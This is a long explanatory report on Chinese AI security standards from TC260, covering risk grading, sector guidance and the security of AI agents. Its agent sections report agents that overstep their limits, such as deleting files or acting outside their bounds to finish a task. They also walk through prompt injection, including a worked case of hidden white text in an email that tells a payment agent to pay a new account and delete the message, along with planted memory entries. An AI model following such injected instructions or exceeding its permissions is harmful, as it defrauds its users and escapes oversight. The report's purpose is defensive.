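They might first disagree about the task. The software supports a decision if a nurse confirms every ranking, but makes the decision if the queue reorders itself. TC260's draft guideline for healthcare favours the first arrangement. It keeps physicians as the decision-makers and requires them to confirm AI diagnostic recommendations and treatment plans, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). It also gives patients the right to refuse AI-assisted care. A hospital with such checks could argue that harm is less likely and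 the grade should be lower. But on a crowded night shift, a nurse may confirm nearly every ranking without properly reviewing it, which would do little to prevent harm.

Likelihood also depends on whether the assessor considers one patient, one hospital or every hospital using the product. If the software overlooks one urgent patient in 1,000 and the department sees 100 urgent patients a day, the risk to a single patient is small, but the department will miss someone about every ten days. If 100 similar hospitals use the same software, they will together miss about ten patients a day. An assessor could therefore rate the same error as "unlikely" or "almost certain".

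A hospital may also be safer with software that has a high risk grade than without it. If nurses working alone overlook two urgent patients in 1,000, the software halves that number and could still be a major-risk application. The grade measures how much harm the application could do, so it helps a hospital decide how carefully to run the software but is little help in deciding whether to use it.

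### What the January 2026 draft guideline requires

TC260's main guidance for these organisations is a draft practice guideline, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (Guidelines for AI Application Security: General Principles). The January draft applies to organisations in every sector, whether or not they serve the public. Most of its duties fall on whoever builds and deploys the system and whoever runs it. A hospital that buys triage software would normally have the second role, and would also have the first if its own staff adapted the model.

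The duties follow the application through seven stages:

| Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Planning | Decide whether the application is necessary, grade its risks, and name the person with primary responsibility |
| Design and development | Audit open-source code, check where training data comes from, and remove illegal content and private information |
| Verification | Test the system according to what it does |
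| Deployment | Block hostile instructions in the input, check for known vulnerabilities, and secure the cloud, server or device |
| Operation and monitoring | Watch for malicious input and prepare for incidents |
| Continued evaluation | Repeat the tests every year and whenever the risks change |
| Retirement | Move users to a replacement, then destroy the model and any data that the organisation need not keep |

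The most demanding rule applies at the planning stage, when each organisation involved must assess its "maturity" in AI security, meaning how well it can manage the risks. Its maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk level. If the hospital's triage software is at the fourth risk level, the software company and the hospital must both reach the fourth maturity level for the stages they handle. An organisation that falls short must improve or hand its part to another. A large city hospital could perhaps reach that level, but a county hospital with two IT staff would probably need an outside company to do the work.

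In January 2026, nobody could apply this rule using finished standards. The draft relies on one national standard for grading and another for maturity, but gives no standard number for either. The grading standard came out six months later, and only as a draft.

The tests at the verification stage depend on the application. Systems that generate content need protection against illegal, misleading or inaccurate output. Systems that control physical devices must avoid unplanned collisions, violent shaking and repeated stalling. For systems involved in major decisions, testers look for backdoors and check whether people can understand how the system reaches its results and whether the results remain reliable when someone interferes with the input. For triage software, a tester could leave out a patient's temperature or misspell a symptom and see whether the ranking changes.

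The draft sets no pass marks for these tests. Each organisation chooses its own targets during planning and later tests the system against them. If the system narrowly misses, the developers adjust the model and test again, and if it misses by a lot, they go back to the design. It would be hard to write numerical limits that suit both a bank and a steelworks, but without them a hospital can pass by setting itself a low target.

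People must also be able to intervene. The draft recommends that organisations plan for one-step human takeover, a return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown. For a hospital, shutdown means that nurses rank patients themselves again, so they need to stay in practice. (The draft does not mention this.)

Where an AI application affects people's physical safety, the draft encourages organisations to arrange relief in advance and to pay it immediately after a serious accident, whoever is to blame. Establishing who was at fault when an AI system injures somebody can take a long time, because these systems are hard to explain and sometimes produce false information.

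TC260 does not seem to have finalised the guideline by December 2026. The secretariat put a companion guideline for individual users out for comment on 13 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guide*, and released the final text on 24 August, according to USITO. The companion advises people to get AI services from legitimate sources and to remember that the answers may be wrong. It was surely easier to finish because it does not depend on a grading system that is still under discussion.

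### Sector rules for hospitals, schools and banks

Organisations are meant to follow the general principles first, and then the document for their own sector as well. The healthcare and education drafts went out for comment in June 2026 as practice guidelines, with a deadline of 24 June. According to Sina, TC260's AI working group treated the six sector documents as national "guiding technical documents" when it voted on them in July. Because guiding technical documents belong to the national standards system, the change would raise the sector documents' status, but they would remain non-binding guidance.

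Banks and insurers already have stronger guidance from their own regulator, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which published 32 points on AI on 18 June 2026. Xinhua reports that institutions must grade their AI risks, control which high-risk applications they allow into use, and have humans supervise the critical steps of those applications. The regulator also said it would punish violations. One principle of the guidance is that whoever uses the AI is responsible for it, according to Legal Daily's *32项指导意见规范金融领域人工智能健康发展* (2026). A bank therefore remains responsible for a bad loan decision even if a supplier provided the software.

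Grading will probably first have real consequences through regulators. TC260's draft describes how to grade an application, and a regulator can decide what happens to one with a high grade. China Briefing suggests that the upper levels could eventually bring extra filing, assessment or licensing requirements.

### The ethics guideline

The planning stage of the January draft includes an ethical risk assessment, for which the draft refers to a 2021 TC260 guideline. The committee has since written a newer one, taking comments on a draft until 26 April 2026 (LexisNexis, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, 2026) and releasing the final version on 19 May. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that it was launched at a conference on internet civilisation in Nanning.

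The guideline has nine principles, including fairness, privacy and human control, and describes six kinds of impact, including overreliance on AI and strain on the environment. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) sets out the duties of each group. Developers should not focus only on performance metrics. This is sensible advice for triage software, which could score well overall but miss a rare, deadly condition. Service providers should let people opt out, collect as little data as possible and be able to intervene in an emergency.

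SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes the guideline as a reference, especially for smaller companies, that creates no new rules. SESEC also reads it as putting national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being, which seems to conflict with one of its nine principles, "Life Above All Else". The final version appeared only 23 days after the comment period closed. The vague wording probably sped this up, since companies have little reason to contest principles that nobody will test them against.

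### Robots in factories

In factories, an AI system's mistake can injure someone directly. In March 2026 the secretariat published *工业具身智能安全标准化研究*, a research report on industrial embodied AI, meaning AI that controls machines in a factory or warehouse. The report contrasts these machines with ordinary industrial robots, which repeat a programmed movement, usually behind a fence. The newer machines perceive their surroundings and decide what to do, often right next to people.

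One danger in the report is a robot arm on a car assembly line that speeds up unexpectedly and crushes a worker against a fixture. Electronic fences and stop buttons may react too slowly, because the worker cannot predict what the machine will do. Another is dust that disrupts the laser navigation of a whole fleet of mobile robots and halts the factory's logistics. The report also warns that faults and attacks can combine. For example, an attacker could disguise the vibrations of a worn gear as normal, so the maintenance system raises the alarm too late.

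The report found no security policy or complete set of standards specifically for these machines, in China or abroad. It proposes eight new standards covering network protection, data, algorithms, models, human–machine interaction and evaluation, and recommends starting with network and data security. It lists safe collaboration between people and machines as a research topic, but not among the first standards to write. That order is natural for a cybersecurity committee, but it leaves the risk of a machine crushing a worker to later standards or to China's existing safety standards for robots.

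The report's survey of foreign standards is not very reliable. For example, it describes ISO/IEC 38507 as a governance framework for industrial robots that requires backup hardware, but the standard is guidance for boards of directors on their organisations' use of AI. The report's descriptions of factory hazards are more convincing and do not depend on the survey.

Provinces are also writing guidance. Jiangsu, a major manufacturing province, issued guidelines for 2026 that consider the different security needs of companies of different sizes, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026).

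### Evidence that organisations use the standards

TC260 has published little about how many organisations follow its AI standards. In August 2025 it put out a list of nine cases of AI security standards in use and took comments for a week, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on AI security standard application practice cases*. The list is evidence that some organisations had applied the standards in ways the committee wanted others to copy. It is very weak evidence of wide use, since the committee chose the cases and China has more than 5,300 AI companies, by the count China Briefing cites. The report on factory robots likewise recommends running pilot projects and promoting the best across the industry.

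Pressure from buyers will probably matter more than examples. China Briefing expects state-owned companies and regulated industries to ask in their tenders for conformity with the grading standard before any law requires it. A software company that wants to sell to hospitals would then have to grade its product even though the standard is voluntary.

The police also check whether organisations follow their own security rules. Yicai reports that the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau considers unused equipment and unenforced rules the most common form of false compliance. If an organisation cannot prove it followed a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of poor management. This gives a hospital a good reason to keep records of its tests and reviews. It could also make a small hospital wary of adopting a long voluntary guideline that it lacks the staff to follow.

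## Security controls for AI agents

TC260's chatbot tests would miss an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice and then reports the payment accurately. The committee covers agents separately in three documents. Framework 3.0 lists four agent risks and has an appendix on managing them. A practice guideline of 1 July 2026 covers deploying and using agents, and a draft published four weeks later covers how agents interact. None is binding, though a mandatory standard for agents that serve the public is in preparation.

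Wen Yuheng, who researches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the Framework will matter anyway. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster's news service, Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. Wen also said that agents now have their own entry in the list of risks because their online actions can affect the physical world, whereas in earlier decades people mostly moved activities from the physical world online.

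### Safe answers and unsafe actions

The chatbot tests look at answers one at a time. An agent works through a chain of steps, such as opening a mailbox, finding an invoice, looking up the supplier and making a payment, and small failure rates accumulate along the chain. Suppose each step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent of one another. The chance that a 20-step task is safe throughout is then:

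0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If each step an agent takes is safe 99% of the time, and steps fail independently, nearly one 20-step task in five would include an unsafe step. Only about 37% of 100-step tasks would be completely safe. If each step were safe 90% of the time, which is the pass mark for answers in the chatbot rules, just 12% of 20-step tasks would be safe. For 95% of 20-step tasks to be safe, each step could fail only about once in 390 times.

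In practice, failures cluster because an agent that misreads its task at the start will probably get several later steps wrong too. In the extreme case, only 1% of tasks would go wrong, but every step in them would be unsafe. Attackers raise the risk because they can keep trying. If a malicious email fools an agent 1% of the time, someone who sends 200 of them has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

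The calculation also treats all unsafe steps as equally harmful, although opening the wrong file matters much less than paying the wrong person. Suppose only two of the 20 steps can do lasting harm. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is about 2%. If a person checks both and catches nine errors in ten, that chance drops to about 0.2%. Checking the other 18 steps as well would take ten times the effort and prevent much less harm. This is a good reason to concentrate the strictest controls on a few kinds of action, such as payments and deletions.

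A company also can't assume that an agent is safe because its underlying model passed the chatbot content tests. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee cite 2025 research in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they were built on.

Testing the whole agent once before launch would help but would not be enough, because each part of it can change afterward. The supplier may update the model, or an employee may connect a new tool. Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Xinhua in July 2026 that people used to look for a single flaw and patch it, but an agent combines a model, data, tools, permissions and business processes, and a fault in any of them can cause problems in the others.

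In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that compliance testing still lacked regular, professional tests of guardrails, as well as tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.

### Identity and permissions

The four agent risks in Framework 3.0 roughly correspond to four parts of an agent: the account it acts under, the model that plans its work, the tools it calls and its memory.

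An agent uses credentials, such as a password or a digital key, to get into other systems. TC260 describes three risks: an attacker may steal the credentials, someone may impersonate the agent, or the organisation may give the agent too much authority. The last is probably the most common, because the easiest way to set up an agent is to let it do whatever its user can do.

Giving an agent broad access to a company's files is riskier than giving an employee the same access. An accountant with access to every folder will normally open only a few, but an agent that misunderstands a request or follows an attacker's instructions can go through all of them in minutes.

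The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. An agent that schedules meetings needs to read calendars and add entries, but it doesn't need to delete entries or open the payroll. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences applied this principle to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a user's computer and became very popular in China in early 2026. In *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist for staff and students, the university told them to run the agent under a separate account with few rights and never as an administrator.

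Limiting an agent's account is not enough for some tasks. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the bank, and a fraudulent payment would come from the same authorised account as a correct one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent may take there. Security teams also have to check on whose behalf the agent acts and whether each task stays within its limits.

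Cybersecurity agencies from five countries gave similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies want a central system to decide on each action while the agent is running. They also warn that managing privileges carelessly can "change the impact of a buggy agent from minor to catastrophic".

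If an agent's permissions are so narrow that it has to ask for more access several times an hour, its user will start approving requests without reading them, or will give it broad access to stop the interruptions. An organisation that wants to maintain least privilege needs to work out in advance what access the agent's ordinary tasks require.

### Reasoning and planning

An agent with the right permissions can still misuse them. TC260 lists three forms of this: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, strays from a sensible course of action, or starts working towards an attacker's goal. The causes may be weak reasoning, a change in the agent's surroundings or deliberate interference.

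Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and it deletes the largest folder because nothing in it has changed for three years. The agent had permission to delete files and did free up space, but the folder was the company's tax archive. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on a Chinese university's website, warns that OpenClaw may similarly delete emails, business data or passwords, or send them to outsiders, because it ignores or misreads an instruction. According to the notice, small or outdated models are especially prone to this.

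Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but the model shouldn't be the only safeguard. TC260 also cites reports of models that acted outside their limits to complete a task. It says faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when an agent can run programs and use the network while the restraints on the model, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring are all too weak.

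Controls outside the model still work when its reasoning fails. In June 2026, the news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published a security guide for assistant agents. According to Xinhua, the guide requires agents to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a mistake can affect, and requires a person to review high-risk operations. In the tax archive example, the agent could have moved the folder to a recycle bin, and a person would have had to approve permanent deletion.

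Human review only works if there isn't too much of it. An agent that completes 50 tasks a day, with 20 steps each, would generate 1,000 approval requests a day if someone had to approve every step. Reviewing only the two riskiest steps in each task would reduce that to 100, which one person could perhaps manage with some care. The reviewer also needs to see what each action would affect. A request that reads "Delete folder, 40 GB" is much less helpful than one that lists the folder's contents and who last used it.

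### Tools

Tools such as search engines, databases, payment services and plugins let an agent act on other systems. TC260 lists four dangers: attackers may take over a tool, tamper with it or contaminate the answers it returns, and the agent may overload it with requests.

Contaminated answers are the hardest to deal with, because the tool may be working perfectly. A search tool can correctly return the full text of a web page that includes an instruction to the agent, which the site's owner has hidden from human readers. The agent receives its user's request and the page's text as the same kind of input and may follow both, a problem known as prompt injection. The OpenClaw notice describes how such an instruction could make the agent run malicious commands and hand over control of the computer.

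TC260 also lists injection among the model risks in Framework 3.0, where it causes the model to bypass its guardrails and produce illegal content. That is the problem for a chatbot, but an agent's text may be harmless while the tool call it makes next is dangerous.

The Xinhuanet guide requires defences against prompt injection at the input. It also requires a gateway that every tool call must pass through. A gateway can apply simple rules, such as allowing a database tool to read records but not change them, or refusing any payment above a certain amount. These rules apply whether or not the model detects an attack, but they only cover dangerous actions that someone foresaw. For example, a gateway that only limits payments won't stop an agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger.

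Overload is simpler to solve. An agent stuck in a loop can call a paid service thousands of times before anyone checks the bill, but a limit on the number of calls or the total cost will stop it. Flaws in plugins are more of a supply-chain problem, because users normally get plugins from someone else.

### Memory

Many agents have a short-term memory, which holds the current conversation and task, and a long-term memory, which stores notes from earlier work, often in a form the agent can search by meaning. TC260 warns that an agent may keep information it should have discarded or store information in a distorted form, and that attackers may plant false entries or steal what is stored.

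Planted memory entries make prompt injection last longer. Without long-term memory, a malicious email can affect only the task in which the agent reads it, but an agent with long-term memory may save a note such as "this supplier has a new bank account" and use it a month later, after everyone has forgotten the email.

The Xinhuanet guide requires agents to keep sessions separate, encrypt what they store and protect it against tampering. Encryption helps against theft but does little against entries planted in memory, because the agent writes those itself with valid access. Keeping sessions separate works better, but it removes much of the benefit of long-term memory.

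A compromise would be to record where each entry came from, as the draft of GB/T 45652 proposed for training data, and accept changes to important facts only from some sources. An agent could treat a bank account number from the company's supplier database as reliable and one from an email as unconfirmed.

The guide also recommends connecting assistants to an authoritative knowledge base and suggests the archive of Xinhua, the state news agency that runs Xinhuanet. This suggestion is partly an advertisement. A news archive may help an agent answer questions about public events or government policy, but the agent can't use it to check whether a supplier has changed banks.

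### Matching controls to the risk

The Framework's appendix on agents, the *Agentic AI risk management framework*, directly follows an appendix on grading. TC260's general criteria for grading AI also make sense for agents. A mail assistant that only drafts replies for one employee needs few controls. It needs more if it can send the replies, and more still if a phone maker installs it on millions of devices, where one flaw affects every user at once.

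The Xinhuanet guide also has five levels, but they measure how strong an agent's protections are. L1 is basic compliance, L3 covers the agent's whole life cycle, and an L5 agent should withstand skilled, persistent attackers. A buyer could use both scales by grading the job's risk first and then looking for an agent with strong enough protection. But the guide and TC260's grading method have different authors, so a level 4 risk doesn't necessarily call for an L4 agent.

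### The July 2026 guideline on deploying and using agents

TC260 wrote its practice guideline on agents quickly, during the rush to install OpenClaw. On 22 March 2026, the national computer emergency response centre and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published their own advice on OpenClaw for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). TC260 opened the consultation on its draft on 31 March and closed it on 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final text came out on 1 July.

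According to USITO, the guideline is for individuals as well as organisations, although MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* presents it as guidance for companies. It is based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on network data. These are binding even though the guideline is not. If a company's agent sends customers' personal information to strangers, the company may have broken the law even if it followed TC260's advice.

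The guideline divides an agent's life into four stages: assessment, deployment, operation and retirement. Universities' advice about OpenClaw and similar guidance from abroad help show what each stage involves in practice.

**Assessment.** Before installing an agent, an organisation has to compare what the agent can do with what the task needs. According to the OpenClaw notice, the software can run system commands, read local files, call outside services and install its own extensions. A daily email summary needs almost none of these abilities. The organisation also has to consider what data the agent will handle. UCAS told its users to keep bank details, university passwords and confidential research away from OpenClaw, which for some tasks amounts to advice not to use it. The assessment has to cover whoever sets up the agent as well, because strangers who charge a fee to install OpenClaw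 may leave a backdoor, according to the notice.

**Deployment.** Many of the problems with OpenClaw were ordinary configuration mistakes. Older versions accepted connections from any network by default, and the notice cites monitoring data showing more than 340,000 copies open to the public internet. UCAS adds that the software didn't require a login by default and stored the keys to AI services as plain text, so an intruder could copy them and run up charges. In its checklist, UCAS tells users to close the connection to outside networks, turn on authentication with a random token of at least 32 characters, and replace any keys that may have leaked.

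Once an agent is running, someone has to watch what it does and be able to stop it. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI research institute, expects identity checks, permission controls, behaviour audits, anomaly monitoring and real-time response to become important in supporting agents, Xinhua reported. Customers are asking for records too. A company that supplies robots to hotels said its clients used to worry mainly about data leaks, and now want to know why the AI made a decision and whether they can trace a fault.

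An agent's log has to include what the agent read as well as what it did. If the log records only that the agent made a payment, an investigator can't tell whether the cause was a faulty model, a careless user or a hidden instruction in an email. But a log of everything the agent reads will contain a lot of personal and confidential information, so it also needs protection.

**Retirement.** Switching an agent off doesn't cancel its access. Its credentials may still work, and so may a mail-forwarding rule or scheduled job that it set up. Australia's government guidance, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, warns that poor decommissioning can leave lingering access and unintended activity. An organisation should cancel the agent's credentials, look for anything it left running, delete the memory it no longer needs and keep the logs in case a problem emerges later. Retirement is probably the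 easiest stage to neglect, since nobody is waiting for the result. Giving the agent its own account from the start makes this stage much easier, because an organisation can't cut off an agent that uses an employee's password without also locking out the employee.

### When agents deal with other agents

The deployment guideline covers an organisation and its own agent. On 29 July 2026, TC260 published a draft practice guideline on the security of interactions between agents, with comments due by 12 August. Digital Policy Alert links the draft to AI developers, telecoms and internet services, online marketplaces, software companies and cloud providers.

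TC260 doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December, nearly four months after the comment period closed. The deployment guideline was final only 11 weeks after its own comment period closed. This one may be taking longer because the subject is less mature. Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, said in November that connections between agents from different owners and platforms were still in technical trials, according to Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

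When AI agents work together, each has to establish which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent represents. For example, if a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a trip, the assistant may contact an airline's agent and a hotel's agent, and the hotel's agent may contact a payment agent. Seven national standards from June 2026 provide some of the basis for these checks, including identity codes and common formats for interaction and tool calls, according to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026).

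The traveller's spending limit also has to reach the payment agent intact, and no agent along the way should be able to raise it. One way to do this is to pass on a narrow, temporary permission, such as one payment of up to 800 yuan to this hotel before midnight. Passing on full access to the traveller's bank account would be simpler but much more dangerous.

Messages between agents can also carry prompt injection. An attacker could plant a harmful instruction in a guest review, and the hotel's agent could copy it into its reply. The agent's identity code would still be genuine, so the assistant has to treat a message from an identified agent with the same caution as a web page.

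Using several agents also makes an unsafe step more likely. If three agents each carry out 20 steps, and each step is safe 99% of the time, the chance that all 60 are safe is about 55%, again assuming the steps are independent. When something goes wrong, each company has only its own part of the record. The traveller can see that the booking failed and the hotel can see that it received a valid request, but neither can see what happened in between.

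The four agent risks in Framework 3.0 mostly concern a single agent and its tools. TC260 discusses groups more directly in the entry on robots, where it warns about malicious members and faults that spread from one machine to the next. Software agents can fail in similar ways, so the interaction guideline should cover these group risks.

The five countries' guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, treats accountability as a separate group of risks, but TC260's list of agent risks has no equivalent. A vice president for cybersecurity at Siemens told Science and Technology Daily that a trustworthy agent needs a named responsible party and a clear route for escalating problems, as well as a verified identity and defined permissions. If a task involves agents from several companies, the companies would have to agree on these arrangements before the task begins.

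### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its mailbox and bank account so that the agent can pay suppliers. An email arrives that looks like a routine message from a supplier. It also contains white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice but the agent reads. The text is an instruction to pay the next invoice into a new account and then delete the email.

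The first control is a filter on incoming messages. It might well catch white text on a white background, which has few legitimate uses. But an attacker could make the same request in visible text, using the words a real supplier would use to announce a change of bank. A filter that blocked every such message would also block the genuine ones.

Next, the agent should treat the email as information, not as an order. A well-trained model will often do this. If it doesn't, the agent follows the attacker's instructions, but its credentials are unchanged, so the bank still sees a valid login from an authorised customer.

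The attack should fail at the payment tool. The company can set the tool to pay only accounts on an approved list that the agent can't edit. The attacker's account isn't on the list, so the tool refuses the payment even if nobody recognises the attack.

If the list fails, perhaps because someone has already added the false account, a person still has to confirm the payment. The Xinhuanet guide makes human review compulsory for operations involving money in financial services, and a small company would be wise to do the same. The screen has to show the account number and mark it as new, because a reviewer who sees only the supplier's name and the amount, both of which are correct, will approve the payment.

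The controls protect the company much less if one mistake can defeat two of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter and the model together miss 5% of attacks, the approved list fails 1% of the time, and the reviewer overlooks 10% of bad payments. If the failures are independent, one attack in 20,000 succeeds. But if the same person approves changes to the list and confirms payments, someone who believes the false bank details will make both mistakes. The two controls then work as one that fails 10% of the time, and one attack in 200 succeeds, a hundred times as many. The company can avoid most of this added risk by having a second person phone the supplier, on a number it already had, before anyone changes the list.

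If the other controls fail to stop the payment, a daily limit caps the loss, and the bank may be able to recall the money if the company notices quickly. The attacker also told the agent to delete the email, so the company needs a copy of the message and a log that the agent can't alter. Without these, the company may mistake the payment for an ordinary error and leave the agent running.

The approved list protects only payments. Another hidden instruction could still make the agent forward the last hundred emails to an outside address. To prevent this, the company could let the agent write only to known contacts, or have it save drafts for a person to send. The company could also divide the work between two agents. One would read the email and be able to pass on only an invoice number and an amount, and the other would make payments without seeing the email. An attacker could still falsify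 the amount but could no longer send the second agent written instructions. The company can catch a false amount by comparing it with the original order.

### What testers can measure

Some of these requirements are easy to check, while others are closer to aims. The table gives examples from the UCAS checklist, the Xinhuanet guide, TC260's Framework 3.0 and a voluntary pledge on agents. Twenty Chinese organisations launched the pledge in November 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily.

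| Requirement | Source | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Outside networks cannot reach the agent's control port | UCAS | Scan the port |
| The login token has at least 32 characters | UCAS | Read the settings |
| A person reviews operations involving money | Xinhuanet guide | Try to make a payment without approval |
| Sessions have separate memories | Xinhuanet guide | Plant a harmless phrase in one session and look for it in another |
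| The agent resists prompt injection | Xinhuanet guide | Run many attacks and count the successes |
| Companies strive to use models, plugins and skills from reliable sources | Pledge | None for "strive"; a tester can check records of origin |
| AI always remains under human control | Framework 3.0 | None for the whole aim; a tester can time an emergency stop |

The first two tests give a definite answer. The tests of payments and memory can prove that a control has failed, but a pass shows only that the control worked on the routes the tester tried. For example, an agent that cannot pay through the official payment tool may still be able to pay through the bank's website.

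Tests of resistance to prompt injection should measure how often attacks succeed, and it takes many trials to show that the rate is low. If an agent withstands 300 attacks out of 300, a tester can be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But for a 20-step task to be safe 95% of the time, attacks must succeed less than once in 390 times at each step. To show that with the same confidence, the tester would need almost 1,200 attacks, all failing. Even then, the result would be little guide to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and real attackers will change their methods when the old ones stop working.

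Engineers at China Mobile have proposed a broader set of measurements. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out 55 metrics in four groups, with methods that include static checks, tests of the running agent and simulated attacks. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires in January 2027. China Mobile is also a lead drafter of the mandatory agent standard, whose requirements are supposed to be testable, so some of these metrics could become binding.

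The Xinhuanet guide also combines document reviews, settings checks, attempted break-ins and tests of the agent on business tasks. The last two go beyond the security checks in the chatbot standard. An agent can ignore a company's written policy on approving payments, however good the policy is, and only an attempted payment will reveal this.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News (央视新闻) that tests should change with the technology and continue throughout a system's life. Li described combining self-assessment with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Self-assessment could be fairly simple for the company with the mail agent. Each time it updates the model or connects a new tool, it can send itself an email with a hidden instruction to pay one yuan into an account that isn't on the list, and see whether the payment goes through.

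## The mandatory agent standard and the other bodies writing agent standards

China began turning its advice on agents into law in spring 2026. In May, three government bodies published a joint policy on agents, and seven weeks later TC260 had an official project for a mandatory standard. The industry ministry, another national committee and several associations are also writing agent standards, some of which cover the same subjects.

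### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May. Such documents set tasks for government departments but don't create penalties for companies.

The policy both promotes and restrains agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also cited a State Council target for 2027 of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications. The Opinions list 19 uses for agents in areas from scientific research to social governance, according to Xinhua's *China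 unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

The Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously (translation by the China newsletter Sinocism). A strict reading would exclude a program that sorts each email as it arrives but remembers nothing. Such gaps matter less in a policy document than in a mandatory standard, because companies need to know whether the standard covers their products.

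The policy also divides decisions into three classes, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of coverage by the business magazine Caixin: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user always keeps the right to know and the final say. A standard could make this division much more useful by sorting common actions, such as payments and deletions, into the three classes.

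The Opinions call for a system of standards covering agents' technology, products, data exchange, quality, security and certification. They ask departments to speed up work on how agents connect to software and hardware, and to promote a Chinese Agent Interconnection Protocol. They also ask departments to support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. The first mandatory project covers agents in general, although the Opinions suggested a separate standard for each sector.

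### The planned mandatory standard

On 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) issued a list of 29 mandatory standards for ministries to write or revise. The first is *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*, plan 20263116-Q-252, where the Q marks a mandatory standard. Most of the others concern machinery, such as saws, hedge trimmers and air compressors. The agent standard is one of five on the list that don't revise an existing mandatory standard, and its 18-month schedule is the longest.

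Eighteen months from the notice is 27 December 2027. The notice doesn't say when the standard will take effect, and companies normally get some time to adapt. If they get six months, as they did with the chatbot standard, the new requirements will apply from about mid-2028. The schedule could slip if the CAC changes its rules midway, as it did with human-like chatbots.

The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC under its Communist Party name, is in charge of the project and has entrusted the work to TC260. There are three lead drafters:

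- China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator
- CESI, the institute that runs TC260's secretariat
- the national computer emergency response centre, which had already published advice on OpenClaw

The same three will produce an English version. It is the only translation ordered in the notice for any of the 29 standards, so the authorities probably hope foreigners will read the standard.

TC260's AI working group discussed the standard's progress on 18 July, Sina reports. No draft for public comment seems to have appeared by early December. The drafters had used only about five of their 18 months by then, so the lack of a draft isn't a sign of delay.

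The best indication of the standard's content is a telecoms newspaper article that Xinhua republished in July. It lists four dangers: information leaks, loss of control over permissions, tool misuse, and agents departing from the user's intent. These are close to the agent risks in Framework 3.0. The drafters are supposed to turn broad policy limits into technical requirements that a laboratory can test, while leaving companies reasonable room to innovate.

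The standard will cover agents that serve the public. That clearly includes a phone maker's assistant and excludes an agent that a bank builds for its own loan officers, although the bank's agent could do more damage. It is less clear whether the standard will cover an agent sold only to businesses, whose employees then use it to deal with the public. OpenClaw's status is also unclear because anyone can download it and run it at home, without a company providing a service. If the standard doesn't cover free software of this kind, it will exclude the product that caused much of the alarm about agents in early 2026.

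### What mandatory status would change for a provider

Suppose a phone maker lets its assistant pay bills under 50 yuan without asking. TC260's July guideline is voluntary, so the company can keep this feature even if the guideline advises against it. If the mandatory standard requires users to confirm every payment, the company will have to add a confirmation step or withdraw the feature. China's Standardization Law forbids companies from providing products and services that don't meet a mandatory standard, even if no one has lost money.

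The standard is also meant to give regulators a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access. Control over market access would probably matter most to companies, since regulators could use it to stop an agent before launch. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu noted in Legal Daily on 4 December that China's new five-year plan for informatisation calls for better assessment and filing of agents. If the CAC sets up registration for agents as it did for chatbots, it will very likely assess them against the mandatory standard.

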